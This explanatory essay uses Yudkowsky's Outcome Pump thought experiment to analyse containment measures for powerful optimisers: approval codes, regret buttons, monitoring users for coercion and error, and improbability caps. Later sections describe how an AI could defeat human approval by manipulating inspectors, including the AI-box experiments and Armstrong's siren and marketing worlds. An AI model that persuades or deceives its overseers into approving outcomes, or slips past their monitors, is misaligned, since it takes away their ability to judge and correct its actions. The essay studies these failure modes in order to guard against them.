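# Containment measures for powerful optimisers: authentication, monitoring and limits on improbable outcomes

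## The Outcome Pump and the controls proposed for it

An optimiser is a system that makes outcomes that rank high on some criterion far more likely than they would otherwise be. A chess program is a modest example, since it wins far more games than a player who picks legal moves at random. Natural selection and a person with a plan also fit the definition. A powerful optimiser can cause problems when its criterion covers only part of what its user cares about, because it may achieve a high score in a way that the user never thought of and would have refused.

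Containment measures are controls that engineers place around an optimiser to prevent this. They may govern who can accept a result, check that person's state of mind when accepting it, or limit how far the system can push events from their ordinary course. These measures are appealing because nobody has to write down a complete criterion first. A thought experiment about an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, offers a very simple setting for studying them. The device comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

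### The burning building

In Yudkowsky's story, an elderly woman is trapped in a burning building. Her child is outside in a wheelchair, with nobody within earshot, but has an Outcome Pump, a pocket device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If a user connects the device to a coin, specifies heads and flips the coin, it lands heads. The device has no mind. According to the story's physicists, a future containing a reset is inconsistent and so never happens, which means that nobody lives through the failed attempts.

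The device does not accept English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching tools. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, matches it against the scan, and extends the match to her whole body. The user then sets the reset function (Yudkowsky calls it the "future function"), which gives the probability that the device resets time after each possible outcome. Here a reset becomes less likely as the mother gets further from the centre of the building. A few moments after the user presses Enter, the gas main explodes and the mother's body flies out of the wreckage, quickly getting further from the centre. The device has an Emergency Regret Button, but a burning beam kills the user before they can reach it.

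The Outcome Pump did what was specified. The user wanted the mother to live but entered a wish for distance. Yudkowsky explains that the wish sounded safe because people do not consider plans they would rate as terrible; a human helper who heard "get my mother out" would never think of blowing up the building. He compares this with the mistake of some early biologists, who looked only for solutions they would have used themselves. They expected that selection in favour of small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

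### How the device changes the odds

Let P(o) be the probability that an outcome o would have without the device, r(o) the probability of a reset after it, and a(o) = 1 − r(o) the chance that the device accepts it. It helps to picture a series of runs, even if the failed ones never really take place. A run ends in o, with acceptance, with probability P(o)a(o). Let A be the sum of these products over all possible outcomes, which is the chance that a run ends in acceptance of any kind. With probability 1 − A time resets and a new run starts with the same odds. The chance that o is the outcome that finally stands is therefore

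P(o)a(o) × (1 + (1 − A) + (1 − A)² + …) = P(o)a(o) / A.

The new probability of an outcome is its old probability times its chance of acceptance, divided by the sum of these products over all outcomes. Statisticians call this conditioning on acceptance.

In Yudkowsky's coin example, the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, so the chances of acceptance are 1% and 99%. Multiplying these by the fair coin's initial probability of one half gives 0.005 for heads and 0.495 for tails. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives final probabilities of 1% for heads and 99% for tails, so the odds in favour of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1.

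Only the ratios between the chances of acceptance matter, since any common factor cancels. His second example, a mysterious machine that gives out money, depends on this. The user sets the reset probability at 99.999999% for a payment of $10 and at 99.99999% for a payment of $100. The chances of acceptance are then one in a hundred million and one in ten million, so the device makes $100 ten times likelier relative to $10. If, without the device, the machine would pay $10 ten thousand times as often as $100, then $10 is still a thousand times likelier with it, and the user needs a steeper reset function to get the larger payment.

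The explosion has the same explanation. The invented figures below compare a wish for the mother to be outside with a wish for her to be as far away as possible.

| Outcome | Probability without the device | Chance of acceptance, "outside" | New probability | Chance of acceptance, "far away" | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother still inside | 98.99% | 0 | 0% | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
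| Firefighter carries her 30 metres away | 1% | 1 | 99% | 1 in a million | 1% |
| Explosion throws her body 300 metres | 0.01% | 1 | 1% | 1 in a hundred | 98.9% |

Under the first wish, the firefighter stays a hundred times more likely than the explosion because the device is equally likely to accept either outcome. Under the second, the device is ten thousand times more likely to accept the explosion than the firefighter, which more than offsets the explosion's initial rarity. The result depends on how likely each route was to begin with and how steeply the reset function rises. The user in the story chose a function with no ceiling, so, as Yudkowsky remarks, a nuclear weapon would satisfy it even better, and throwing the mother out of the Solar System would satisfy it better still.

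The device conditions on whole histories. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a history ending in a reset was ruled out from its beginning, so the firefighters may already have left the station five minutes before the wish, having seen smoke against the sky. The commenter added that, given how much improbability the device would have to produce over its working life, the more likely history may be the one in which nobody ever discovers it. The user is also part of the history, so what the user sees, decides and does after pressing Enter is subject to the same shift in probabilities as the gas main.

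### Bits of optimisation

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a measure of how strongly an optimiser has acted. He ranks the possible outcomes by preference and uses a reference distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome in the absence of optimisation. The number of bits of optimisation is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability, under that distribution, of a result at least as good as the one that occurred.

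Suppose someone tosses three fair coins and prefers more heads to fewer. Three heads have a probability of 1/8, so that result amounts to 3 bits. Two heads amount to 1 bit, because the chance of two or more is one half. Each additional bit halves the probability, so a one-in-a-million result is about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion result about 40. This logarithmic scale keeps the numbers manageable when the probabilities are very small, such as the chance that shuffling the letters of a book produces a play as good as Shakespeare's.

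If we rank the outcomes in the table by distance, the firefighter's rescue scores 6.6 bits, because without the device the mother gets at least that far in 1.01% of cases. The explosion scores 13.3 bits, which makes it by far the greater feat by the criterion the user entered. If we instead rank the outcomes by what the user really wants, the explosion comes last and scores 0 bits, because every possible outcome is at least as good. The number of bits always depends on the ranking, and a high number doesn't show that the ranking was sensible.

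The count also depends on the reference distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposed measures, describes this "default" as either what one expects to happen if one does not act or what one expects after some default action. The natural choice for the Outcome Pump is what would have happened with the device switched off, but the choice is less obvious for most real systems.

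Readers of the 2008 essay objected that the measure ignores effort, such as the number of trials a process needs. The omission is deliberate. Yudkowsky replied to a related comment that he was measuring the size of the target, not the structure of any particular search for it. In the run-by-run picture of the Outcome Pump, the "far away" wish in the table takes about a million runs on average, but these require nothing from the user. The danger to the user comes from the improbability of the final history, which bits do measure.

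### Adding exceptions to the wish

Forbidding explosions does not fix the wish. In the story, the user adds a clause that makes the device almost certainly reset time if the building's materials spread over too large a volume, and the mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. To show that such exclusions have no apparent end, Yudkowsky drafts a wish in the style of the Open-Source Wish Project, an online effort to write wishes without loopholes. The draft defines the mother as the woman who gave birth to the speaker and shares half their genes. It then excludes an explosion, the walls crumbling so that the building no longer has any boundaries, and a rescue worker bringing out the body after the fire.

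This follows from the formula. An exception lowers the chance of acceptance for one class of outcomes almost to zero. The sum A shrinks, so every remaining outcome, good or bad, becomes more likely by the same factor. The most likely outcome is now the remaining one with the largest product of old probability and chance of acceptance, and the exception does nothing to ensure that this outcome is good.

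Yudkowsky argues that exceptions come from judging consequences. A person rejects a plan to blow up a burning building with their mother inside because they foresee that she would end up dead, not because they have a stored rule against it. An exception added to the wish records only the verdict on that plan, without the judgement behind it, so each new way of getting her out needs another verdict, and the wish grows into an enormous lookup table of opinions about possible histories. He likens this to programming a computer to do arithmetic by entering one sum after another.

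Writing down the judgement itself is also difficult. The user wants the mother alive, unburned and not terrified, so a firefighter is better than a giant purple monster that bursts in and seizes her, though the monster is much better than the fire. The death of the family dog would be a regrettable but acceptable loss, and the death of a stranger would not be acceptable. The user would also have to judge harder cases, such as the loss of a convicted murderer's life or of every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. Yudkowsky grants that all these judgements have a finite Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest message from which one could reconstruct them. But he claims that this message is long, and that a wish is safe only if it includes all of it.

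Some readers thought that he had made patching look worse than it is. One suggested replacing exceptions with positive conditions, such as that the mother be alive and well after the fire and within reach of the people who love her. This is clearly an improvement, because each such condition rules out a vast number of failures at once, including ones that nobody has imagined. In the story, these conditions would have excluded both the explosion and the fall. They do not settle the cases of the dog and the stranger, and the commenter conceded that the approach might not suffice for specifying human values to a superintelligence. Another reader expected manufacturers to sell a deliberately weak device that banned living things from moving fast, falling far or coming near dangerous heat, and that refused to operate when a wish could not avoid these. Most wishes would then fail, and some people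 whom the device could have saved would die. A more general objection was that every patch makes a bad result less probable, even if no set of patches is complete. None of this overturns the point about lookup tables, but it suggests that there are options between a perfect wish and a fatal one.

### Yudkowsky's note of 2024

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay. People had been citing it as proof that he and MIRI once thought it would be very difficult to get superintelligent machines to understand or predict human values, which he says is false. He writes that the central example contains no AI, and would have contained one if the essay had been about what AIs cannot do. The essay's point is the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning how much information a preference contains. This becomes relevant to AI within a larger argument about what one would have to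 get into a superintelligence's goals, since a machine could predict human preferences perfectly and still not act on them.

The argument in the comments continued after the note. One reader thought the essay had aged badly because language models such as InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, usually do what a person means when asked in plain words. Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected superintelligences to know everything relevant about human desires, and that the gap he had in mind was closer to the philosophical gap between "is" and "ought". Another reader pointed to the passages about intelligent genies and said that the essay, as a parable, is plainly about AI.

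A more technical objection was that a thing's algorithmic complexity and the difficulty of learning to predict it are the same quantity, so the note cannot separate them. This seems right, since a model that has learned to predict human verdicts has acquired the information that the essay calls complex. But it does not show that this information governs what the system does. The commenter replied that turning text into action is easy, and that language models given simple prompts usually act properly. Their behaviour is some evidence, but it does not settle how the much more capable systems in Yudkowsky's argument would behave.

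The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so information about what the user wants must come from either the reset function or somewhere outside the device.

### The keypad and the random source

A commenter on the essay objected that giving the device scanners that see through walls makes readers wonder how to describe the mother's movements, which is the wrong problem. The commenter proposed replacing the scanners with a button, or better, a keypad for a PIN code, together with "a failsafe random source". The user would watch events unfold and enter the code when satisfied with the outcome.

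In the formula, the chance of acceptance no longer depends on anything the device measures about the mother. It is close to 1 for histories in which someone enters the code and close to 0 for the rest. (The design also needs a deadline, which the comment does not mention, after which a missing code counts as a rejection.) Suppose the user enters the code only on seeing the mother safe on the pavement. Then she is safe in most of the histories that contain the code. The user does not need to foresee the explosion or the fall from the window, because they would not enter the code after seeing either.

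The new reset function is far shorter than any of the patched wishes, and it copes with far more cases. This does not contradict Yudkowsky on the complexity of values, because the rule is short only in the way that "ask her" is short. It refers to a person, and the person supplies the complexity. (Whether his further claim survives, that no wish to such a device is safe, is a separate dispute.)

The random source guards against a different danger. If every good rescue is very unlikely, conditioning on the code will favour whatever remote chain of events leads to its entry, however bizarre. With a small fixed probability, the random source ends the run and the outcome stands, whatever it is. This allows an ordinary outcome, perhaps a sad one with the mother still inside, where otherwise only an extremely improbable one could occur. The commenter describes this as a limit on the improbability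 that the device can cause.

The comment concedes two remaining risks. The user might suffer a very odd kind of stroke and type the code while the mother is still in the building, or an ideological opponent of the device might hold a gun to the user's head and demand it. Both are cases of false approval, where the approval signal occurs even though the user is not freely and knowingly satisfied. The device cannot distinguish false approval from genuine approval because it registers only the code.

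Another commenter in the thread recalled fiction with a similar mechanism, which a reader identified as Isaac Asimov's stories about a chemical called thiotimoline. As the commenter remembered it, the approval signal is water. The user pours water on the chemical if satisfied with the outcome, and runs some risk that a hurricane forms and soaks it instead. The effects stay small because the chemical is most likely to get wet in the least improbable way. The commenter noted that doing real damage would require locking the chemical in a very strong safe. The same applies to a keypad. Protecting the signal prevents easy false approvals, but if genuine approval is also out of reach, the only outcomes left are stranger than the ones the protection prevented. This is a good reason to have the random source as well as the code.

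The redesign and its admitted weaknesses suggest three controls. Approval authentication, such as a PIN code, checks that the approval signal comes from the authorised user. Access authentication, which checks who may start or instruct the optimiser, would not stop someone forging that signal at the end. Monitoring of the user checks whether they approved freely and understood what they were approving. It addresses the stroke and the gunman, where authentication would succeed because the authorised user enters the correct code. The comment names those risks but does not propose such monitoring. An improbability cap limits how unlikely an outcome the device may bring about, whoever approves it, by requiring that nothing become more than a fixed factor likelier than under the reference distribution. The random source is one way to impose this cap.

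## Requiring a code before an outcome is accepted

A PIN can be required to use a machine or to approve a specific action. Unlocking a phone with a PIN is access authentication, similar to the identity checks AI companies make before giving a customer access. Entering one at a shop's card terminal after reading the amount is approval authentication, because the cardholder is agreeing to that particular payment. An access code on an Outcome Pump would stop a thief from entering wishes. It would not have saved the mother in the burning building, because her child was the device's rightful owner and the explosion came after the child had gained access.

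A lucky guess is also a greater threat to an approval code than to an access code. If a stranger has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing an access code, the chance stays at one in a billion because no reset depends on the guess. An approval code is part of the reset function, so anything that leads to its entry, good or bad, becomes likelier by the factor 1/A, where A is again the chance that a run ends in acceptance. If A is one in a million, the chance of a correct guess rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, so the designer of an Outcome Pump has to account for accidents that a bank can ignore.

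### The regret button

The Emergency Regret Button in Yudkowsky's story gives the user a veto. Every reset function automatically assigns a reset probability of nearly 1 to histories in which someone presses the button, so the device is extremely unlikely to do anything that upsets the user enough to press it. The user in the story can't remember ever pressing it, as expected, because histories that contain a press are almost always reset.

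The device accepts an outcome unless the user presses the button, so it can't distinguish a satisfied user from a dead one. The button therefore makes a death like the one caused by the falling beam more likely, as the earlier figures for the "far away" wish show. Without the button, the explosion had a final probability of 98.9%. Suppose that the user survives 99 of every 100 explosions and always presses the button afterwards, and that they also press it if their mother is still inside. The button then removes 99% of the explosions, which leaves the explosion and the firefighter about equally likely. This greatly improves the mother's prospects, but the user dies in every remaining explosion, so their own chance of dying rises from about 1% to about 50%.

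### Resetting unless the user approves

One reader of the essay proposed reversing the default. The designers would remove everything except the regret button and leave it switched on, so that the reset function depends only on the user's future satisfaction. Time would reset unless the button was switched off with a lengthy password, which anything other than a satisfied user would be extremely unlikely to enter. If the beam killed the user, time would reset because a dead user can't type the password, whereas in the original design the explosion would stand.

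The same reader noted that the password could still fail if the user's brain spontaneously rewired itself so that they hated their mother, because they would then gladly enter it after the explosion. The reader thought this far less likely than a proper rescue. That may well be true of most fires, but the relative probability of the two outcomes changes with the wish.

On LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, a newcomer writing as quinesie suggested a similar device with a plain button instead of a password. This "Outcome Pump 2.0" resets the universe whenever a set period passes without anyone pressing "Accept Outcome". The rule guarantees that the button will register as pressed, but replies pointed out that something other than a person could cause this. A cosmic ray might flip the bit that records the button's state, or the building might collapse on the user and drop a brick on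 the button. A password is meant to prevent such accidents.

Another reply asked what would happen if the device killed the user and destroyed itself. quinesie answered that this depends on how the time machine works. If time resets unless a message arrives from the future, a destroyed device sends no message and the reset takes place. If the device has to trigger the reset, destroying it prevents the reset and the user stays dead. The hardware therefore needs the same default as the reset function. Railway air brakes work this way, since a loss of pressure applies them.

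One commenter on the essay proposed a more elaborate version that replaces the button with a written valuation. An outcome is rejected unless, within a year, a future version of the user writes a code word on a piece of paper, with a statement that the outcome is good enough and that they value it at a certain number of dollars, and puts the paper on the device. Instead of relying on a signature, the commenter identified the user by DNA and the physical continuity of their body. A thief with the code word or a copy of the user with the same DNA would therefore fail the test. The commenter asked whether there were any loopholes, and someone replied that the genie could take over the user's body.

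The device also now needs to read handwriting, recognise DNA and follow a body for up to a year. This brings back much of the sensing equipment that the keypad removed, and each sensor can fail. If the chance of a reset falls as the dollar figure rises, the device would favour the histories with the largest numbers on the paper, and a slip of the pen or a collapse in the value of the dollar could produce a larger number than any rescue would. It would be safer to set a threshold and give every valuation above it the same chance of acceptance.

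The one-year limit adds the deadline missing from the keypad proposal. A longer period lets the user learn more before approving, such as whether their mother recovers from her burns, but it also leaves more time for someone to steal the code or for the user to become confused. No practical deadline would catch every consequence. Another commenter imagined a rescue that leaves open a door that, if closed, would have stopped an assassin's bullet ten years later. The commenter argued that people run such risks whenever they do anything, and accepting them seems reasonable for a rescue by ordinary means.

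### A worked example

Some assumed numbers show how much a code achieves. Suppose the device accepts every history in which the approval signal occurs before the deadline, and no others. Without the device, a genuine rescue followed by the user's approval has a probability of 1 in 1,000, or 10⁻³. Debris hitting a plain button while the mother is still inside has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Of all accepted runs, the share that are accidents is

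10⁻⁴ / (10⁻³ + 10⁻⁴) ≈ 9%.

Now replace the button with a keypad and a ten-digit code. There are ten billion such codes, so even if debris somehow presses ten keys, the chance that it enters the right code is 10⁻¹⁰. The probability of an accidental signal falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁴, and accidents make up about one in 100 billion accepted runs. (The keypad should lock after a few wrong entries. If it allowed a million attempts, the probability would climb back to about 10⁻⁸.)

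The code doesn't help if the user is confused and enters it believing that their mother is safe when she isn't. Suppose this has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and a genuine rescue has a probability of 10⁻³. Then about one in 100,000 accepted runs would be an error of this kind, which most people would consider an excellent record for a rescue service.

Then suppose that the fire is far worse, with no firefighters in reach, so that a genuine rescue followed by approval has a probability of only 10⁻⁹. The keypad, the code and the user are the same as before. But a confused entry is now ten times likelier than a genuine one, and its share of accepted runs is

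10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 91%.

The table shows all four combinations, assuming a confused user is as likely to press the plain button as to enter the code.

| Probability of a genuine rescue and approval | Signal | Genuine approvals | Accidents | Confused approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Plain button | 91% | 9% | About 1 in 110,000 |
| 10⁻³ | Ten-digit code | Over 99.99% | About 1 in 100 billion | About 1 in 100,000 |
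| 10⁻⁹ | Plain button | About 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.9% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | Ten-digit code | 9% | About 1 in a million | 91% |

The code is worth having in both fires. In the worse one, it raises the share of approvals that are genuine from almost nothing to 9%, but only by removing accidental signals. A confused user can still approve the wrong outcome, and these false approvals outnumber genuine ones when the wish is very improbable. A longer code would not prevent them, because the confused user knows the code.

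If g is the probability of a genuine approval and f is the probability of a false one, false approvals make up f/(g + f) of accepted runs. With f at 10⁻⁸, keeping that share below 1% requires g to be at least about 10⁻⁶. The two are equally likely when g is also 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to about 27 bits of optimisation if genuinely approved rescues rank above everything else. Nobody knows what f is for a frightened person outside a burning building, and it may be much larger than 10⁻⁸. As long as f isn't zero, some wishes will be improbable enough for false approvals to outnumber genuine ones.

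The reader who proposed the password was therefore right about the first fire but wrong about the second. The calculation also supports a later commenter on the essay, who disputed Yudkowsky's claim that no wish to the device is safe and argued that only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe. This is nearly true for a device with an approval code, although whether a wish is safe also depends on how reliable the user is.

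### Approving a proposal

quinesie intended the Outcome Pump 2.0 as a model of an AI system. The system would simulate the world, report a projected outcome to a human and wait. If the human accepted, it would carry out the plan, and if not, it would calculate another. The expected failure was "far more benign" than the explosion, since the system would submit inane proposals until someone gave it better instructions or turned it off. A reply pointed to a precedent, the "Last Judge" that Yudkowsky described in a document of 2004. There, a Friendly AI (his term for an AI whose goals are safe for humanity) would at first only work out what such an AI ought to do. The judge would read its report and decide whether to let it act. The reply added a warning that the document now carries an "obsolete" notice.

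The advantage of approval in advance is that a rejected proposal has not hurt anyone, so the design needs no time machine. But the same arithmetic applies. Suppose the system generates proposals at random, one in a billion is good, and the human mistakenly accepts one bad proposal in 100 million. The search will then end with a bad proposal about ten times as often as with a good one. The benign failure that quinesie expected is likely only if good proposals are common relative to the human's mistakes, or if the human gives up before making a mistake. A capable system would not generate proposals at random. That helps if it produces more good proposals, but makes matters worse if it produces bad ones that are more persuasive.

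quinesie also answered the objection about cosmic rays. In the AI version, the accidental button press becomes a flipped bit that leads the system to talk a human panel into something bad. This is less likely than a flipped bit anywhere leading a panel to a bad decision, and people already ignore cosmic rays when they look for the source of a computer error. The critics replied that the comparison is trivially true, since the one event is a special case of the other, and that the cosmic ray was there only to illustrate that an accepted outcome need not be a good one. Both sides have a point. An ordinary computer that submits proposals doesn't make cosmic rays any likelier to hit the wrong bit, so its designers can usually treat that risk as they would in other software. An Outcome Pump does make them likelier, by the factor 1/A.

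### Theft, faults and forgotten codes

The worked example assumed that only the user knew the code and that the keypad worked. Suppose instead that there is a one in ten million (10⁻⁷) chance that a thief has learned the code and enters it while the mother is still inside. In the first fire, this adds one false approval in about 10,000 accepted runs. In the second, thieves account for about 90% of accepted runs, confused users for 9% and genuine rescues for less than 1%. The thief could have any motive, including curiosity about what the keypad is for. Using a new code for each wish would shorten the time in which a stolen code could matter, but the user would have to remember the new code in an emergency.

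The one-in-ten-billion chance of guessing the code also assumed that every code was equally likely, which isn't true when people choose their own. In *On User Choice for Android Unlock Patterns*, Loge, Duermuth and Rostad studied the patterns that people draw on a screen to unlock a phone. Users favour some patterns over others, and among 800 participants, age, gender and experience in IT significantly influenced how long or strong the chosen patterns were. Numerical codes may have different biases, but a birth date followed by two zeros is plainly a poor choice. Falling debris is no more likely to enter it than any other ten digits, but someone who knows the user is. Choosing the code with dice would remove this weakness.

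A keypad fault can bypass a code of any length, because the comparison with the stored code ends in a single yes or no, and the fault can turn "no" into "yes". One commenter on the essay wrote that the device starts to become unreliable when the wished-for event is about as improbable as the sensors reporting bad data, and can hardly do its job at all when the event is much less likely than a malfunction. Another commenter expected corrupted sensor hardware to be a more likely result than an explosion, because a tiny disturbance in a sensitive system can have a large effect. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's story, a wish that is too unlikely makes the time machine break down before the outcome occurs. After such a breakdown, the user at least knows that the wish has failed, which they would not know if the keypad wrongly reported that the code had been entered.

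Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by adding spares, and one reader of the essay suggested running Outcome Pumps in groups of two or three and resetting if any one failed. Keypads could be grouped in the same way. If each of three has a one-in-a-million chance of falsely reporting the code, and the faults are independent, the probability that all three do so together is 10⁻¹⁸. The reader noted that an outside threat could disable the whole group, especially if the devices were close together. Spreading ten of them around the world would protect against a local fire, but the reader wondered whether it would "invite a planet killer astronomical threat". Redundancy doesn't remove causes that affect all the devices at once, and conditioning on a very improbable outcome makes these more likely, along with everything else that leads to acceptance.

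The user's death or a forgotten code is less dangerous on an Outcome Pump than it may seem, because the user cannot then approve the outcome and the pump rejects that history. In the histories that remain, the user is alive and remembers the code. If users forget it one time in ten, the probability of a genuine approval falls by only a tenth. The danger grows when the user is unlikely to survive or remember the code. If the user is dying of smoke inhalation, for example, somebody or something else enters the code in a larger share of the accepted histories. The design also rejects any rescue in which the user dies to save their mother, even if they would gladly have made that sacrifice. In a real machine without time travel, a forgotten code wastes a good result.

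If a second person, such as the user's sister, also has the code and either sibling can approve an outcome, the death or forgetfulness of one no longer matters. But a thief could then take the code from either of them, and the probability of a confused approval roughly doubles. If the device requires separate codes from both, the probability of independent confusion is 10⁻¹⁶, which is negligible even in the second fire. However, the siblings are breathing the same smoke outside the same building, so their confusion may not be independent. If there is a one in ten billion chance that both wrongly believe their mother is safe and enter their codes, such cases will make up about 9% of accepted runs when a genuine rescue has a probability of 10⁻⁹. That is much better than the 91% with a single code, provided that both siblings are there to approve a genuine rescue and nobody is forcing them to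 approve a false one.

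## Watching the user for coercion, manipulation and error

The rightful user can enter an approval code while ill, threatened, deceived or mistaken. The stroke and the gunman are two such cases, and other readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised the rest. A designer could try to catch these cases by having the device monitor the user as well as the keypad.

### Four kinds of false approval

In a bodily malfunction such as the stroke, the user enters the code without making any judgement. Under threat, the user knows the outcome is bad and enters the code anyway. Manipulation changes the user's judgement, so they sincerely approve of something they would have refused the day before. In an honest error, the user's judgement is sound but they are mistaken about the facts, as when the user sees firefighters carry out a neighbour wrapped in a blanket and takes her for their mother.

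| Kind of false approval | What a monitor could observe | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily malfunction | Abnormal pulse or brain activity; no confirmation the next day | A disturbance that leaves the readings normal |
| Threat | A duress code; the refusal of a second approver somewhere else | A user too frightened to use the duress code; a hostage out of sight |
| Manipulation | A sudden change in what the user says they want; the objections of someone who has not heard the same argument | A slow change; an argument that wins over both approvers |
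| Honest error | A conflicting report from the hospital; a correction during a waiting period | An error that outlasts the wait; a fact that nobody thinks to check |

A duress code is a second code that looks valid to an attacker but signals a threat. On an Outcome Pump, entering it would trigger a reset, so the pump would never accept a history in which the user entered it. Any accepted history that still contained a gunman would be one in which the duress code failed, perhaps because the user panicked and forgot it or because the gunman had learned about it from the manual.

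Vital signs are not a reliable way to detect coercion or error when the user is standing outside a burning building. Their pulse would race whether or not anyone was pointing a gun at them, and it would also race if they had mistaken a neighbour for their mother. A second approver waiting at the hospital would catch that mistake.

A waiting period helps somewhat against all four kinds. If the device requires the code again 24 hours later, a stroke victim will probably be in hospital by then, the neighbour will have given her name, and the user will have had a night to reconsider whatever argument persuaded them. The gunman would have to hold the user for a day, though he could instead leave with a hostage. The drawback is that a user who collapses from exhaustion after a real rescue may miss the second entry.

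### One more condition to meet

An Outcome Pump with a monitor accepts a history only if someone enters the code and the monitor reads "normal". Every history that meets both conditions becomes more likely by the same factor, including those in which the user is in trouble and the monitor fails to show it. The sensor may have slipped off the user's wrist, or the user may have had a rare kind of stroke that leaves the pulse steady. The pump would not favour steady-pulsed strokes over others if it had no monitor, but with one, almost all the strokes that still occur are those the monitor misses.

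Let g be the probability of a genuine approval and f that of a false one, as before. Let s be the share of genuine approvals that the monitor passes, and m the share of false approvals that it misses. False approvals then make up

mf / (sg + mf)

of accepted runs. The monitor improves this figure whenever m is smaller than s, which is an easy standard to meet. But most accepted outcomes are genuine only if mf is smaller than sg. The monitor's misses have to be rare compared with genuine success.

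The next table applies the formula to the worse of the two earlier fires, where false approvals are ten times as likely as genuine ones. The split between the four kinds and the monitor's pass rates are invented.

| What lies behind the code | Probability without the device | Share that passes the monitor | Share of accepted runs, no monitor | Share of accepted runs, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
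| Genuine approval | 10⁻⁹ | 9 in 10 | 9% | 39% |
| Bodily malfunction | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1,000 | 45% | 0.2% |
| Threat | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 10 | 36% | 17% |
| Manipulation | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | All | 2% | 9% |
| Honest error | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | All | 7% | 35% |

The monitor more than quadruples the share of accepted runs that are genuine approvals and nearly eliminates malfunctions. Manipulation and honest error, which it cannot detect, then account for 43% of accepted runs, up from about 9%. The monitor would have to catch all but about one in 1,100 false approvals, of every kind, to keep them below 1% of accepted runs. In the milder fire, where a genuine rescue is a million times more likely, false approvals are so rare that the monitor makes little difference.

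False alarms can also distort the result. Suppose the monitor rejects any user with a racing pulse. A user who has just seen their mother alive is likely to have one, so, contrary to the designer's intent, the device favours rescues that leave the user unmoved and histories in which the user happened to take a sedative beforehand.

### Defining "without coercion"

A designer might try to make freedom from coercion a condition of the wish instead of adding sensors. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined a genie that could predict the results of any action. The user could ask it for any course of events that ends with them saying "thanks genie, great job" without coercion. The genie would in effect rely on the user to judge success or failure.

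A reader called Nick replied that formalising coercion is itself an exhaustive problem. He thought forbidding the genie to affect the user's brain except through the senses would be a big first step, though the genie could still make a powerful argument that the user doesn't really want their mother to live.

Someone asked Nick whether he meant "magically strong" arguments or ones that convince by giving good reasons, which would be valuable even if their conclusions were unwelcome. Nick meant the first kind, which the questioner doubted was possible. The questioner accepted that an argument might be more convincing than its truth warranted if it indulged a person's biases or unconscious inclinations, but could not imagine one that did this while going against the person's inclinations. Nick didn't claim to know that such arguments exist. He considered it conservative to assume that they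 do, because that assumption carries less risk of disaster if wrong. He also mentioned the AI-box experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out.

The sceptic may well be right about magical arguments, but the biases they concede are still a problem. An Outcome Pump needs only an event that sways this particular user on this evening, not an argument that would work on everyone. An exhausted carer, for example, may already be half inclined to think that a death was for the best.

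Manipulation might be impossible to measure even with a good definition. Suppose a doctor tells the user that their mother would have lived in constant pain. If this is true and the doctor is answering a question, the remark gives the user a reason to consider. If someone sent the doctor because the remark would get the user to enter the code, it looks much more like manipulation. A sensor on the user would record the same thing in both cases.

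Another reader put more trust in questioning the genie. The user would ask it to describe its plan and correct it until the description was satisfactory. A genie that is clueless rather than malicious has no reason to hide an explosion. Someone objected that people have virtually no intuition for very improbable events, so the harm would be less obvious and might come later. The reader who favoured questioning replied that a person can see that a result is bad without following every step that leads to it. That seems right about explosions but is less reassuring about side effects that nobody thinks to ask about. It also assumes that the description wasn't selected for how well it satisfies the listener.

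### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong, in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), examined what happens when something does make that selection. He begins with a superintelligent AI that is evil but tightly constrained. It designs future worlds and presents them to human inspectors, along with a plan for bringing each one about. The constraints force it to do this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds.

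Armstrong expects such an AI to design a "siren world", a world that inspectors find irresistible but that conceals something hideous. He describes one that he thinks would fool him. It looks wrong and scary at first, but with a hint of something more. As he studies it, it seems to confirm his half-formed ideas about what makes life worthwhile, and it resolves each doubt as it arises. The suffering is hidden at a level of complexity no human mind will reach.

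The inspectors judge a world by their "inspection criteria", which include their values, their ways of following up a first impression, and every clever plan they have for finding out what is going on. These criteria are still far simpler than a whole future universe, so many possible worlds could meet them all and still be dreadful in other respects.

The argument doesn't depend on an evil AI. If such an AI could design a siren world, then that world already exists among the possibilities, and an unrestricted search for the world that best meets the criteria could find it. Armstrong takes seriously the reply that genuinely good worlds should be more common, since being happy is easier than faking happiness over hidden misery. But he points to another danger, which he calls marketing worlds. These need not hide any evil. They score highest because everything in them serves to impress the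 inspector, whereas people in a genuinely good world don't spend their time telling a hypothetical observer how happy they are. He compares a world of independent, happy people with one of human-like puppets whose controller can make them appear to feel anything. If the controllers of both worlds know the inspector's scale, the puppets will probably score higher.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noticed a milder version of this in shops. Tastiness used to be a fair guide to whether food was healthy, but it no longer is, because manufacturers can now search a much wider range of products than people once had to choose from.

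A monitor on an Outcome Pump is an extra check, and extra checks don't solve the problem. Suppose inspectors filter worlds by a summary score, put the survivors through automated tests, and then look briefly at the rest. The search will favour worlds that score well, pass the tests and look seductive to the inspectors.

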